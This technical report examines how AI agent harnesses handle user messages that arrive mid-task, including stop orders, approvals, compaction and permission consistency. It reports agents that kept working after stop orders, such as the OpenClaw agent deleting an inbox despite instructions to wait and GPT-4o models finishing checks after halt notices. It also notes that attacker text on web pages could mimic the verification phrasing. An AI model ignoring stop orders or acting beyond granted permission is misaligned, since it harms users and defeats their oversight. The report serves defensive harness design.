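Users often type while an agent is working, and the harness controls when the model reads their messages. Even with the correct origin label, a message can reach the model too late or appear after a question the user had not seen when they wrote it. The best time to deliver a message depends on whether it is an answer, a correction or an order to stop.

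### Hold, insert or abort

A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a request and handing control back to the user. It can include many model calls and tool calls. When a message arrives during a turn, the harness can hold it until the turn ends, insert it at the next tool boundary (after the current tool calls finish and before the next model call), or abort the turn and start a new one with the message in the input. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* uses "queue" for holding a message and "steer" for inserting it.

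| What the harness does | Answer to a question | Correction | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the message until the turn ends | May appear after newer questions and results | The agent finishes the wrong work first | The agent completes everything it had planned for the turn |
| Inserts it at the next tool boundary | The model reads it before its next decision | Applies from the next step, but earlier steps may need undoing | The running tool call finishes first |
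| Aborts the turn and restarts | Throws away useful work for no reason | Wastes unfinished output | Fastest, though jobs already dispatched may continue |

Holding all messages until the turn ends can also cause a deadlock. If the agent asks a question and waits for the answer within the same turn, the harness will never deliver the answer. The harness therefore needs a separate way to deliver answers during the turn.

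OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through chat apps, supports several of these methods. By default, it inserts all waiting messages in order of arrival before the next model call. In "followup" mode, each message gets its own later turn, so if "yes" and "stop" are both waiting, the agent could complete the deployment before it reads "stop". "Collect" mode merges waiting messages into one later turn, so the model would read both before acting. In "interrupt" mode, OpenClaw aborts the run and starts on the newest message.

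Harnesses also differ in how they handle requested tool calls that have not started. OpenClaw now delivers a user's message only after all the requested calls have run, so if the model requests three file deletions in one output and the user types "stop" during the first, all three files are still deleted. Older documentation, preserved in a copy of the project called openskynet, describes a steering mode that cancelled pending calls. Cancelling is safer when the user wants the agent to stop, but cancelling for every message would also drop useful work when the user types "thanks".

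A user's correction can arrive just after the agent has finished the turn it was meant for. Before February 2026, the Codex app added messages to a turn in progress by using the command for starting a turn. If the server had just finished the old turn, the message started a new one, as Lin (2026) explains in *feat(app-server): turn/steer API (#10821)*. A correction such as "Not that file" would then have become a new request, after the work it was meant to correct had ended. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* now has a separate command for adding text to the turn in progress. It returns an error if no turn is active, and the app can specify which turn it means. According to OpenAI, the old method also applied settings sent with the message, such as a different sandbox policy, only from the next turn. The new command doesn't accept such settings, so an app can no longer appear to tighten the sandbox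 for work already under way.

A stop order is easiest to handle if it comes from a button or key, because a harness cannot reliably tell whether "stop" at the start of a message means "stop working" or "stop using tabs". The harness must still decide what to do with queued messages. Under Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt lifecycle*, part of a standard for connecting agents to code editors and other clients, the cancel command drops every message that the agent has received but not yet inserted. A user who types "use the test server" and then cancels may need to send the correction again. Background jobs on the agent's published list keep running, because stopping them requires separate commands.

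### A "yes" that got the wrong reply

A harness can deliver messages promptly and still match them with the wrong replies. This happened in claude-agent-acp, an adapter from the makers of the Zed code editor that connects Claude Code to clients through the Agent Client Protocol. In February and March 2026, timvisher-dd (2026) traced the bug in pull request 353, *fix: stale PostToolUse notifications and background task output leak*.

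The adapter controls Claude Code through a software library, the SDK. It sent the user's prompt to the SDK, read the output until a message marked the result of the turn, and then returned control to the client. The trouble began when a background shell command finished just after that message:

1. The agent starts a shell command in the background and asks the user a question.
2. The SDK sends the result message, and the adapter stops reading.
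3. The command finishes, and the SDK sends a task notification.
4. The notification starts another model turn, which the user did not request. The model notes that the task is complete and that it is still waiting for an answer. A second result message ends this turn.
5. The user types "yes".
6. The adapter starts reading again, finds the output from steps 3 and 4, and returns it as the reply to "yes".

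In all three test runs before the fix, the reply to "yes" was the leftover text, ending with "still waiting on your answer". It came back in one millisecond, too quickly for a model to have read the "yes". In all three runs after the fix, the reply took 9 to 19 seconds and included the calls that created the approved files.

The immediate fault was that an approval seemed to have no effect, which is less harmful than a false approval. But a user who sees "still waiting on your answer" will naturally type "yes" again. If the agent has meanwhile acted on the first "yes" and asked another question, the second "yes" could approve an action the user doesn't know about.

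The SDK already delayed the result message while background subagents were running, but not while background shell commands were. Claude Code's own terminal interface hid the problem by showing the extra turn as it happened. In the fix, the adapter pauses briefly after the result message, then checks the SDK's internal queue for a task notification. If it finds one, it reads to the end of the extra turn before returning control to the client.

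A notification that arrives after that brief pause can still end up in the next reply, and the adapter then only logs a warning. The three clean runs show that the fix works when the notification arrives in time, but they are too few to show how often it arrives late. The fix does nothing when the turn ends in an error, and it relies on private parts of the SDK that could change. The pull request was still open in mid-March.

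timvisher-dd concluded that a proper repair has to come from the SDK, which could delay the result message for shell commands too or signal when it has nothing left to send. The signal seems better, because a background command such as a web server may run for days, and a turn that waited for it would never end.

The adapter's mistake was easy to make because the first version of the protocol treated a prompt and a turn as a single exchange. benbrandt's *v2 Prompt Lifecycle*, a proposal for the second version, ends the request as soon as the agent has inserted the user's message into the conversation. The agent returns a message ID and reports separately when it is running or idle, including when a finished background job has made it start working. The client therefore has no reason to treat the next output as a reply to the latest message. The proposal also rules out matching messages by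 their content or order of arrival, which fails when a user sends the same text twice, several clients share a session, or the agent inserts a message late.

The model may not have read a message that has been inserted, so a client that marks an inserted "stop" as "delivered" could give the user false confidence. The second version also lets a client attach a key to each message. If the connection fails and the client sends a "yes" again with the same key, the agent recognizes the repeat and does not insert a second "yes".

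### Binding an answer to its question

A message ID identifies a user's message, but not the question it answers. OpenAI describes an asynchronous question tool that can record this link. The model calls the tool with a question, the application displays it, and the model continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. When the user replies, the application returns the answer as the tool call's result, under the original call ID.

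Suppose the agent asks "Deploy now?" and, a minute later, "Delete the old logs?" If the user then clicks "yes" under the first question, the answer enters the transcript with that question's call ID. The ID links the answer to "Deploy now?" even if the second question and several job reports appear between them.

In the Zed bug, this link would not have removed the leftover output. But the application could have recorded the question as answered when the user first clicked, despite the leftover output, so a second click on the same question could not have approved anything new.

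Many users will ignore the button and type "yes" in the ordinary input box. If only one question was open and on the screen when they began typing, the harness can reasonably treat the reply as an answer to it. If two questions were open, it should ask which one the user meant. It should not count any question that appeared after the user began typing.

Binding also doesn't show what else the user knew. If the tests fail while "Deploy now?" is on the screen, the harness can withdraw the question and ask a new one that mentions the failures.

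An answer can also arrive after the question no longer matters. Under the Agent Client Protocol, when the user cancels the agent's current work, the agent must treat that work's pending permission requests as not approved. It should ignore any answer that arrives after the cancellation is complete, so that a late click on "Allow" does not restart the work.

### When the user does not answer

A harness that waits indefinitely for an answer can leave a long job stuck overnight over a minor question, while one that continues after a time limit may act without permission. OpenAI advises applications that let a question expire to return an explicit no-answer result and let the model decide how to proceed.

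For a time, Claude Code continued automatically when the user didn't answer a question. Thariq, the Claude Code team member who made that change, explained on Hacker News that users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. Thariq apologized and wrote that the feature should have been optional and listed in the changelog from the start.

Since version 2.1.200, the agent waits indefinitely unless the user sets a time limit. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), when such a limit expires, the harness takes whichever option is selected, or none if the user has selected nothing, even if one is marked as recommended. A user who selects "Deploy now" but leaves the desk without confirming could therefore return to find the new version deployed.

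A time limit is reasonable for a question about a preference, such as the colour of a chart, where a wrong guess is easy to fix. For permission, silence should count as a refusal. In either case, the harness should label the entry as a timeout so that the code that checks permission doesn't treat it as a human answer.

### How well models handle changes partway through

Once the harness has delivered a message, the model still has to act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks such as shopping and finding routes. The agent began with an incomplete or faulty request, then received another message from the user that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or retracted a detail. This message arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as it had in an earlier, uninterrupted run.

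All six models dated from 2025. After the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. After a correction, Opus completed 54%, compared with 2% without it, so the model used the new information. Retractions made less difference, because agents often succeeded without them. A retraction in this benchmark removes an unnecessary detail from the request, so these tasks don't test how agents respond when a user withdraws permission.

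These scores partly reflect how hard the web tasks are. In the comparison runs, the agents received only the original, faulty request, so those runs do not show how often they would have succeeded with the full request from the start. One failed run better illustrates the difficulty that interruption adds. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The agent could acknowledge the change and still report times for the old route, because the "From" field on the map still held the old address. A correction has to be made in the outside system as well as in the transcript. In the deployment example, an agent told to use the test server would have to change the deploy command's settings, even if it had already written "Understood".

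*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first published in October 2025, looked at changes that arrive while a model is still reasoning. The researchers stopped open models from 2025, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They inserted an update to the problem and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

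About 80% of the errors after updates involved what the paper calls self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the update was correct and kept solving the original problem, although its instructions had warned that updates might come. The researchers then added a short text in the model's voice after each update, saying that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier mathematics sets but not on the harder problems.

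That remedy would be risky in an agent that reads web pages, because an attacker could write the same words on a page. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured suggests that the model might treat them as genuine.

In the same paper, a model that continued from its partial reasoning with the added text usually needed fewer tokens in total than one that started again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the total never exceeded 110% of the tokens needed without an update. Restarting after 90% of the reasoning would bring the total to about 190%, if the second attempt took as long as the first. That is a good reason not to discard everything after an ordinary correction, though the wasted tokens hardly matter when the user orders the agent to stop.

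### Whether models stop when told to

A model can read an order to stop and keep working. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this in June. An agent chose its own commands to check a server's disk space, memory and load. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it must issue no further commands. Munirathinam either appended the notice to a command's output or inserted it as a message in the conversation.

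| Where the notice appeared | Model | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation message | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tool output, later experiment | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool output, later experiment | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The two OpenAI models ran about 2.5 more commands after the notice, essentially the rest of the check. When the notice came as a message, they tended to finish the job and then mention that someone had asked them to stop.

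Agents are partly right to disregard the notice when it appears in tool output, because they are supposed to distrust instructions in text from outside. The runs that delivered the notice as a conversation message are closer to a user typing "stop", and their result is more worrying. But those runs cover only two models from 2024, the commands were harmless, and the notice was formal text with a machine-readable header. A plain "stop" from the user might have worked better.

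Another experiment used simulated tools and six models, including Claude Sonnet 5. When the notice appeared in tool output, the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of these, and none of the others stopped in more than 5 of its 20 runs. In a second set of 120 runs, the harness scanned every tool result and ended the run as soon as it found the notice. This necessarily worked every time, because stopping no longer depended on the model.

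A harness can treat a user's stop button the same way. It should block new tool calls before telling the model why.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described an incident in which the agent OpenClaw did not follow an instruction to wait or several orders to stop. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from an email inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, Yue gave this instruction while the agent was already archiving mail from other accounts.

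The agent began deleting email. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it by phone and ran to the computer that hosted it. The agent stopped only when Yue killed all the processes there, according to a message Yue later sent it, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

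Yue's explanation was compaction, in which a harness replaces older entries with a shorter version. The same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which apparently dropped the instruction to wait. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents this cause as Yue's report, not as an established fact. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue recalled deleting all the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's files beforehand, but wondered whether one had remained.

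SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence against compaction, because the question restated the instruction and the model could agree even if the instruction was missing from its input when it made the deletions.

The failure of the stop messages needs a separate explanation. In the older documentation that openskynet preserves, OpenClaw's default was "collect", which holds messages until the run ends. Yue's setting is unknown, but if it was "collect", the model would not have read any of the stop messages while it was deleting. Alternatively, the model may have read them and continued, as the agents in Munirathinam's tests did.

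The current default might not have saved the inbox either. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* states that steering does not interrupt a tool call already running. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single command deletes messages in a loop, the next tool boundary comes only after the loop finishes.

### What a shortened transcript must keep

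Compaction changes what the model reads, but the user's chat window may still show the whole conversation. The user can reasonably assume that an instruction visible on the screen still applies. The Agent Client Protocol lets an agent report each compaction to the client and include the summary, so a user could notice if a restriction is missing from it. But both the report and the summary are optional, and few people will check a summary while the agent is working.

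Losing a restriction or a revocation is more dangerous than losing a grant. The worst summary keeps the user's "yes" and drops the later "stop", because it brings a withdrawn approval back to life. A harness should therefore carry the following through every compaction:

- restrictions that still apply, in the user's own words, such as "don't action until I tell you to"
- each grant, with its conditions, the question it answered and the version of the facts on display at the time
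- each revocation, linked to the grants it ended
- open questions and their call IDs, so that a late answer still has a question to attach to
- background jobs that are still running, with their IDs

The harness can add these entries to the model's input again after each compaction. It should copy them word for word rather than have a model rewrite them, because "suggest what to delete, but wait" can easily become "clean up the inbox" in a summary. The list uses some tokens, but the harness can shorten it by removing grants that the agent has used up and restrictions that the user has lifted.

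Ordinary code cannot reliably tell which free-text user messages are restrictions. The harness could keep every user message, which usually takes little space compared with the tool results. Or it could ask a model to pick out the restrictions and have the user confirm the list.

Even a restriction that survives compaction is only text, which the model may overlook. For an inbox, the harness could give the agent tools to search and read mail but not to delete it. The agent would submit a list of proposed deletions, and the harness would delete exactly the messages the user approved.

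## Which ordering guarantees permissions need

A harness can keep grants and revocations outside the transcript, but other programs need them too. A user may approve a deployment on a phone while the agent runs on a server and its subagents run elsewhere. Each place has its own copy of the permissions, and the copies change at different times. A consistency model is a guarantee about which orders of events participants in such a system may observe. Researchers developed these models for computer memory and databases, and the models differ in how they guarantee the order of a user's "yes", a "stop" and a deploy call.

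In the examples below, a shared permission record shows whether the agent may deploy. A "yes" or a "stop" changes the record, and a deploy call goes through only if the copy it checks allows deployment.

### Four consistency models

Linearizability is the strictest of the four. Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), required every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its response. If one operation's response comes before another starts, everyone must see them in that order. If they overlap, either order is acceptable, but everyone must see the same one.

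Suppose the user presses "stop" at 14:00:00 and sees a confirmation at 14:00:02. A deploy call that starts at 14:00:03 must fail, so the confirmation means that no later call will go through. A call that starts at 14:00:01 overlaps with the "stop", so it may succeed or fail. An operation can also take effect before its response arrives, so a deploy call that timed out may still have succeeded.

Lamport defined sequential consistency in *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs* (1979). The result of any execution must be the same as if all operations had run one at a time in some order, with each participant's operations in the order it issued them. This order doesn't have to match real time, so a deploy call that starts a minute after a confirmed "stop" may count as earlier if the agent has not yet seen any effect of the "stop".

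Causal consistency, which Ahamad and colleagues formalized in *Causal Memory* (1995), orders only operations that could have influenced one another. It uses the happens-before rules, except that reading a stored value takes the place of receiving a message. Participants may see concurrent operations in different orders.

Eventual consistency promises only that the copies will agree at some point after the changes stop.

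| Model | A "yes" | A "stop" | A deploy call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Applies everywhere once confirmed | Blocks every call that starts after the confirmation | Has one agreed place in an order that fits real time |
| Sequential consistency | Has the same place in the order for everyone | May not block a call that starts later | Has one agreed place, which may not fit real time |
| Causal consistency | Never appears without what the user had seen | Binds anyone who has seen it, or seen something that depends on it | Has no agreed order relative to a concurrent "stop" |
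| Eventual consistency | May appear before the report it answers | Arrives at some point, with no time limit | May rely on a copy of any age |

### Session guarantees

Some promises cover only what one participant sees during a series of operations. Terry and colleagues defined them in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data* (1994):

- **Read your writes:** A participant's later reads reflect its own earlier changes. After sending "stop", the user will not open the settings page and find deployment still allowed. The agent may still see the old setting.
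- **Monotonic reads:** Once a participant has seen a change, its later reads never go back to an earlier state. An agent that has read "stop" will not later find the old "yes" in force. A summary that keeps the "yes" and drops the "stop" breaks this guarantee.
- **Writes follow reads:** If a participant reads something and then makes a change, everyone sees the two in that order. If the user reads a report of three failures and answers "Fine, ignore those three", nobody sees the answer without the report before it.

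Another guarantee, monotonic writes, keeps one participant's changes in order, so a user's "yes" followed by "stop" cannot arrive in the reverse order. All four guarantees are useful to an agent, but none limits how long a "stop" takes to arrive.

### Removing the boss, then posting

*Don't Settle for Eventual* (Lloyd, Freedman and colleagues, 2011) presented COPS, a data store that provides causal consistency across distant data centres. High Scalability, a blog about large computer systems, retells an example Freedman used to explain it. Someone removes their boss from their friends group on a social network, then posts that they are looking for a new job, and a friend reads the post.

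With eventual consistency, a distant data centre might receive the post first. Its copy of the friends group would still include the boss, who could read the post. Causal consistency prevents this because the same person made both changes, so the post depends on the removal.

COPS enforces the order by sending each change with a list of the changes it most directly depends on. The receiving data centre makes the new change visible only after confirming that it has the listed ones, so in the example, the post doesn't appear there until the removal has arrived.

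The same problem can occur when a programmer messages a subagent that has standing permission to deploy new versions. The programmer sends "Don't deploy anything more" and then "Version 3 is in the release folder", but the two messages travel by different routes.

| Subagent's transcript with eventual consistency | Subagent's transcript with causal consistency |
|---|---|
| "Deploy each new version when it's ready" | "Deploy each new version when it's ready" |
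| "Version 3 is in the release folder" | "Don't deploy anything more" |
| The subagent deploys version 3 | "Version 3 is in the release folder" |
| "Don't deploy anything more" | The subagent does not deploy |

To get the right-hand column, the harness can attach the first message's ID to the second and hold the second until the first is in the transcript. This does not make the revocation arrive sooner, so if both messages are late, the subagent can still deploy version 2 before they arrive.

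Causally consistent storage can still expose protected content if a program reads the permission and the content separately. In an example from Lloyd and colleagues, Alice restricts a public photo album to friends and then adds new photos. A program serving Eve, who is not a friend, reads the access list before Alice restricts it and the album after she adds the photos, so Eve sees them. Reading the album first can fail too, because Alice might later delete the personal photos and make the album public again. The program could then combine the old private album with the new public list.

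An extended version of COPS solves this with a get transaction. The program requests both items at once, and each arrives with its version number and its dependencies. If the album depends on version 2 of the access list but the program received version 1, it fetches version 2. The transaction takes at most two rounds of requests and no locks.

An agent can make the same mistake as Eve's program when it emails a report to a distribution list. The agent reads the list, the user removes a client from the list and adds confidential prices to the report, and the agent then reads the report. Both the list and the report were accurate when the agent read them, but emailing that report to that list would send the prices to the removed client. A harness that stores dependencies can detect that the report requires a newer list and fetch it before the agent sends anything.

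### The "new enemy" problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system stores more than two trillion access lists and keeps copies in tens of data centres. The paper gives two examples of the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access sees content added afterwards.

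In one example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they inherit its list. If the system applies these changes in the wrong order, Bob can read the new documents. In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add text to that document. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new text.

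Charlie acts because Alice asked, but she may have asked by phone, and Zanzibar would have no record of the call. COPS would treat the two changes as concurrent, because it only tracks influence that passes through its own data. Zanzibar instead relies on well-synchronized clocks, one of the remedies Lamport proposed for this problem. Google's Spanner database gives each change to an access list a timestamp. If one change could have influenced another, even through an outside channel, the first change gets the earlier timestamp.

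To protect new content, Zanzibar issues a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie:

1. When Charlie saves the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may change the document. Zanzibar checks the latest access list and returns a token that encodes the time of the check.
2. The application saves the token together with the text.
3. When Bob tries to read the text, the application sends the token with its request. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the list that is at least as recent as the token.

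If T₁ is the time of Bob's removal, T₂ the time in the token and T₃ the time of the list used to check Bob's access, then T₁ < T₂ ≤ T₃, so the check takes the removal into account. In the folder example, the new documents do not yet inherit the folder's list in the state before the move, and any later state includes Bob's removal.

Both examples can also occur with agents. A subagent may inherit its session's permissions, as the documents inherit the folder's list. If the programmer withdraws the session's permission to deploy and a colleague then adds a subagent, the new subagent must not inherit the withdrawn permission.

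In the document example, suppose the programmer withdraws permission at 14:00 and phones a colleague, who uploads version 3 at 14:05. The agent's permission service has a 13:55 copy of the record.

| Transcript without a token | Transcript with a token |
|---|---|
| Version 3 is available | Version 3 is available, with a token for 14:05 |
| Permission check, using the record from 13:55: allowed | Permission check, using a record from 14:05 or later: refused |
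| The agent deploys version 3 | The agent asks the user |

The harness should handle the tokens itself, since a model might omit or invent one. Google made its tokens unreadable to applications partly to discourage developers from choosing their own timestamps.

Tokens let Zanzibar answer most requests from nearby copies, and it responds to more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. But a check with a token for version 3 could use a record from 14:05 and miss a "stop" that the user sent at 14:06, after the upload. For changes to content, Zanzibar checks the latest list without an earlier token, and this is a better model for a deploy call. Even then, Pang and colleagues do not require the check and the change to happen in one transaction, so a revocation could arrive between them.

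### How far causal consistency goes

Causal consistency ensures that anyone who sees the user's "yes" can also see what the user had seen before saying it. It does not by itself prevent the mistake in the original deployment example, because the "yes" and the test failures are concurrent and can appear in a transcript in either order. The harness still has to check what the user had seen.

Concurrent grants and revocations need another rule. One person may use a laptop to approve a deployment while a colleague uses a phone to forbid it. Causal consistency alone would let one copy of the record show "yes" and another show "stop" forever. COPS makes the copies agree. By default, it treats one of the conflicting changes as the later one and lets it overwrite the other. This is dangerous for permissions because the "yes" might overwrite the "stop". COPS also lets developers supply their own rule,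 and a safer rule would make "stop" override any concurrent "yes". Someone who has seen the "stop" can still restore permission with a new "yes", because the new "yes" is not concurrent with the "stop".

This rule settles what the record shows, but it can't undo a deployment. In the "wait, stop" example, the message and the deploy call were concurrent. If they reach different copies of the record, one copy can accept the "stop" while the other lets the call through. To prevent this, both must pass through a single point that handles one before the other. If the "stop" comes first, the call fails. If the call comes first, the harness can at least tell the user that the "stop" was too late.

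The permission check and the deployment have to happen as one operation at the point of decision. Herlihy and Wing proved that a system is linearizable if each object in it is. But even if the permission record and the deployment server are both linearizable, the permission can change after the agent reads the record and before it calls the server.

Deciding at a single point adds delay because distant participants have to wait for messages to travel between copies. Herlihy and Wing showed that linearizability itself never forces one operation to wait for another to finish. During a network failure, the system cannot guarantee both linearizability and an answer to every request, a result known as the CAP theorem.

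A social network with millions of readers has good reason to accept weaker guarantees in exchange for faster responses. An agent that spends several seconds on each model call can usually wait another fraction of a second to check permission before a deployment. If it cannot reach the service that decides permissions, it should wait or treat the lack of an answer as a refusal. It can continue reading files and running tests, which rarely need such a strict check.

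### Consistency models for agents

In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026), Yu, Ni and colleagues argued that agents' shared memory had no formal consistency model. They wanted a model to specify when and in what order one agent's changes become visible to others, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated entries. They expected this to be harder for agents than for computer hardware, because agents rarely declare what their work depends on and two entries can conflict in meaning even if they are stored in different places.

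Khan's June study of stale generation supplies part of such a model. It defines five anomalies, or ways simultaneous work can go wrong. The permission examples in the table are this report's additions, since Khan's model has no users, grants or revocations.

| Anomaly | What happens | Example with permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Shared information changes while an agent is writing output based on it | The record changes to "stop" while the model writes a deploy call |
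| Causal cascade | An agent's work stands although another agent has withdrawn the result behind it | A deployment goes ahead under a plan that its author has retracted |
| Tool-effect reordering | Tool calls take effect in a different order from the one in which the agent issued them | A private report goes online before the call that restricts access to it |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that has disappeared since it planned the call | The harness removes the deploy tool after a "stop", but the model still calls it |
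| Split view | Two agents read different values from different copies | One agent sees "yes" and another sees "stop" |

Khan arranges four of these into levels. Level 0 allows all four. Level 1 rules out stale generation, level 2 also rules out causal cascade, level 3 adds tool-effect reordering to those ruled out, and level 4 rules out phantom tools as well. Khan notes that this is one of 24 possible arrangements. Split view is not in the levels because it requires several copies of the data, which Khan models separately.

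Proof-checking software verified that the programs for detecting the four anomalies match the anomalies' definitions, except that the causal cascade detector can raise false alarms when a log does not show which work was withdrawn. For each level above 0, the software also verified a design that prevents the anomalies that level rules out. The proofs depend on the locks in the underlying programming language working correctly. Khan also confirmed that a consistent snapshot at the start does not rule out stale generation, so a check at the end is necessary.

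The tests on real models cover less than the proofs. For level 2, one agent planned how to handle a support ticket, another carried out the plan, and a supervisor could retract the plan. Across 600 sessions with three small models, the supervisors retracted 120 plans. Work based on those plans survived in all 120 cases without protection and in none with it. The design guarantees this outcome, so the test mainly shows that the method runs with real models. The method can discard an internal result but cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

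Tool calls took effect out of order in unmodified software. LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a component that runs all the tool calls from one model output at the same time. Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to happen in order, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. The models put two or more calls into one output 33 times, and in 24 of those the steps took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that did not yet exist. The delays and effects were simulated, so the rate is weak evidence about real deployments.

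In all 33 cases, the transcript listed the results in the correct order, so a model or a person reading it would have seen no sign of the error. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem but took longer than running them together.

Khan found little evidence on how common the anomalies are in practice. The detector found no stale generation in 600 recorded runs from existing agent frameworks, where agents mostly exchange messages and rarely change shared data. But when four agents added to the same block of memory at the same time in the agent platform Letta, 18 of 24 additions were lost.

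### Misreading a correct history

Ordering guarantees could be much less useful for agents than for databases. A database client is code that follows fixed rules when it reads a value, but a language model may read "yes" followed by "stop" and deploy anyway.

Models misused correct information in both Munirathinam's tests of stop orders and the TicToc tests of timestamps. Khan also found that a fresher value does not always change what a model does. Khan compared the decisions agents made when a value was missing with those they made when given the value that arrived later. Reviewer agents reached a different decision in all 43 cases, engineer agents in 18 of 33, and editor agents in none of 100.

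The objection is strong if the design relies on the model to enforce permissions, but much weaker if ordinary code decides whether a call may run. The code needs the strictest ordering guarantee because its decision is final, while the model mostly needs a causally ordered transcript with plain notes about what the user had and had not seen.

Some misreadings can still do harm. If the user has approved deployments to both a test server and the public server, the model can choose the wrong one, and the permission check will allow it. The model can also tell the user that it stopped in time when it did not. The harness can reduce the risk of a false report by showing the user the outcome directly, but preventing a deployment to the wrong server requires narrower permissions.

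## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

An agent's permission can change between the check and the action, so a correct check can still let through an action that is no longer permitted. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may read a file, then opens the file by name. If an attacker makes the name point to another file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked.

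A harness makes the same error if it finds a "yes" in the permission record, the user then types "stop", and the harness deploys anyway. It therefore has to check permission at the commit point, the moment the action takes effect on the outside system.

### Why agents widen the gap

An ordinary program usually acts a fraction of a second after a check, but an agent has to wait for the model in between. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues put one reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for agents that use a web browser. If a person has to approve the action first, the gap can grow to hours.

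Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source browser agents on 14 tasks in which the page could change while the model was planning. In one task, the agents were supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 after they had read it, and all ten bought the ticket. Three agents identified buttons by their place in the page's code instead of by screen coordinates, so they didn't click an advertisement that had moved over the right button. This didn't help with the ticket, because only the price had changed. For the same reason, an approval has to record the facts it was based on as well as the action's target.

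Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the gap between one tool call and the next. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. In 56 of them, they judged, the agent could go wrong if data changed between the call that read it and a later call that relied on it. They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
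- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 14% of the vulnerable plans. It judged the tools by their descriptions and ignored what the user had asked for.
- Joining two risky calls into a single tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer ran in between.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, though the average gap shrank by 95%. A vulnerable sequence is one in which a change could have done harm, whether or not one did. Joining the calls was the most useful defence, but a "stop" can still arrive during the remaining gap, which lasts a fraction of a second.

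### Binding an approval to one action

The standard remedy in databases is optimistic concurrency control, which Khan's document server, S-Bus, also uses. A program works on data without locking it, and the database rejects the program's updates if the data has changed in the meantime.

Locking the data first avoids throwing away finished work. Khan recommends it for agents when wasting a model call is worse than blocking another agent. It suits permissions badly, though, because if an agent locked the permission record while the model was working, the user's "stop" couldn't take effect until the lock was released.

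UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes an approval record that fits the optimistic method. With an atomic check added, the procedure is:

1. The harness writes down the exact action, including the operation, the target, the content and the version of each fact that the decision depends on. It calculates a digest of this description, which is a short code that changes if any part of the description changes.
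2. The interface shows the description to the user. If the user approves, the harness stores the digest with the approver's identity, an expiry time and a random number that makes the approval valid only once.
3. At the commit point, the system that carries out the action checks that the approval is unrevoked, unexpired and unused, that the requested action has the approved digest, and that every listed fact is still at the listed version.
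4. If everything matches, the system marks the approval as used and applies the action. Steps 3 and 4 form one atomic operation, so no other change can come between them.
5. If anything fails to match, the system applies nothing and reports what changed. The agent can then prepare a new action and ask again.

The slides set the expiry at 15 minutes. They also warn against stretching an old approval to cover a new situation.

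In the original deployment example, the user typed "yes" before any test report appeared, so the approval would list "no test report". The check would then find a report of three failures. The server would refuse the call, and the harness would show the user the failures and ask again.

Suppose the programmer then fixes the code and the tests pass. While that report is displayed, the user approves deploying version 4 to the public server.

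| What happens before the commit point | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Everything matches | The server deploys version 4 |
| The user types "stop" | The user has revoked the approval | The server refuses |
| A second test run fails | The test report has a newer version | The harness asks again and shows the failure |
| A colleague changes the code, and the agent tries to deploy the result | The digest differs | The harness asks again |
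| The agent chooses another server | The digest differs | The harness asks again |

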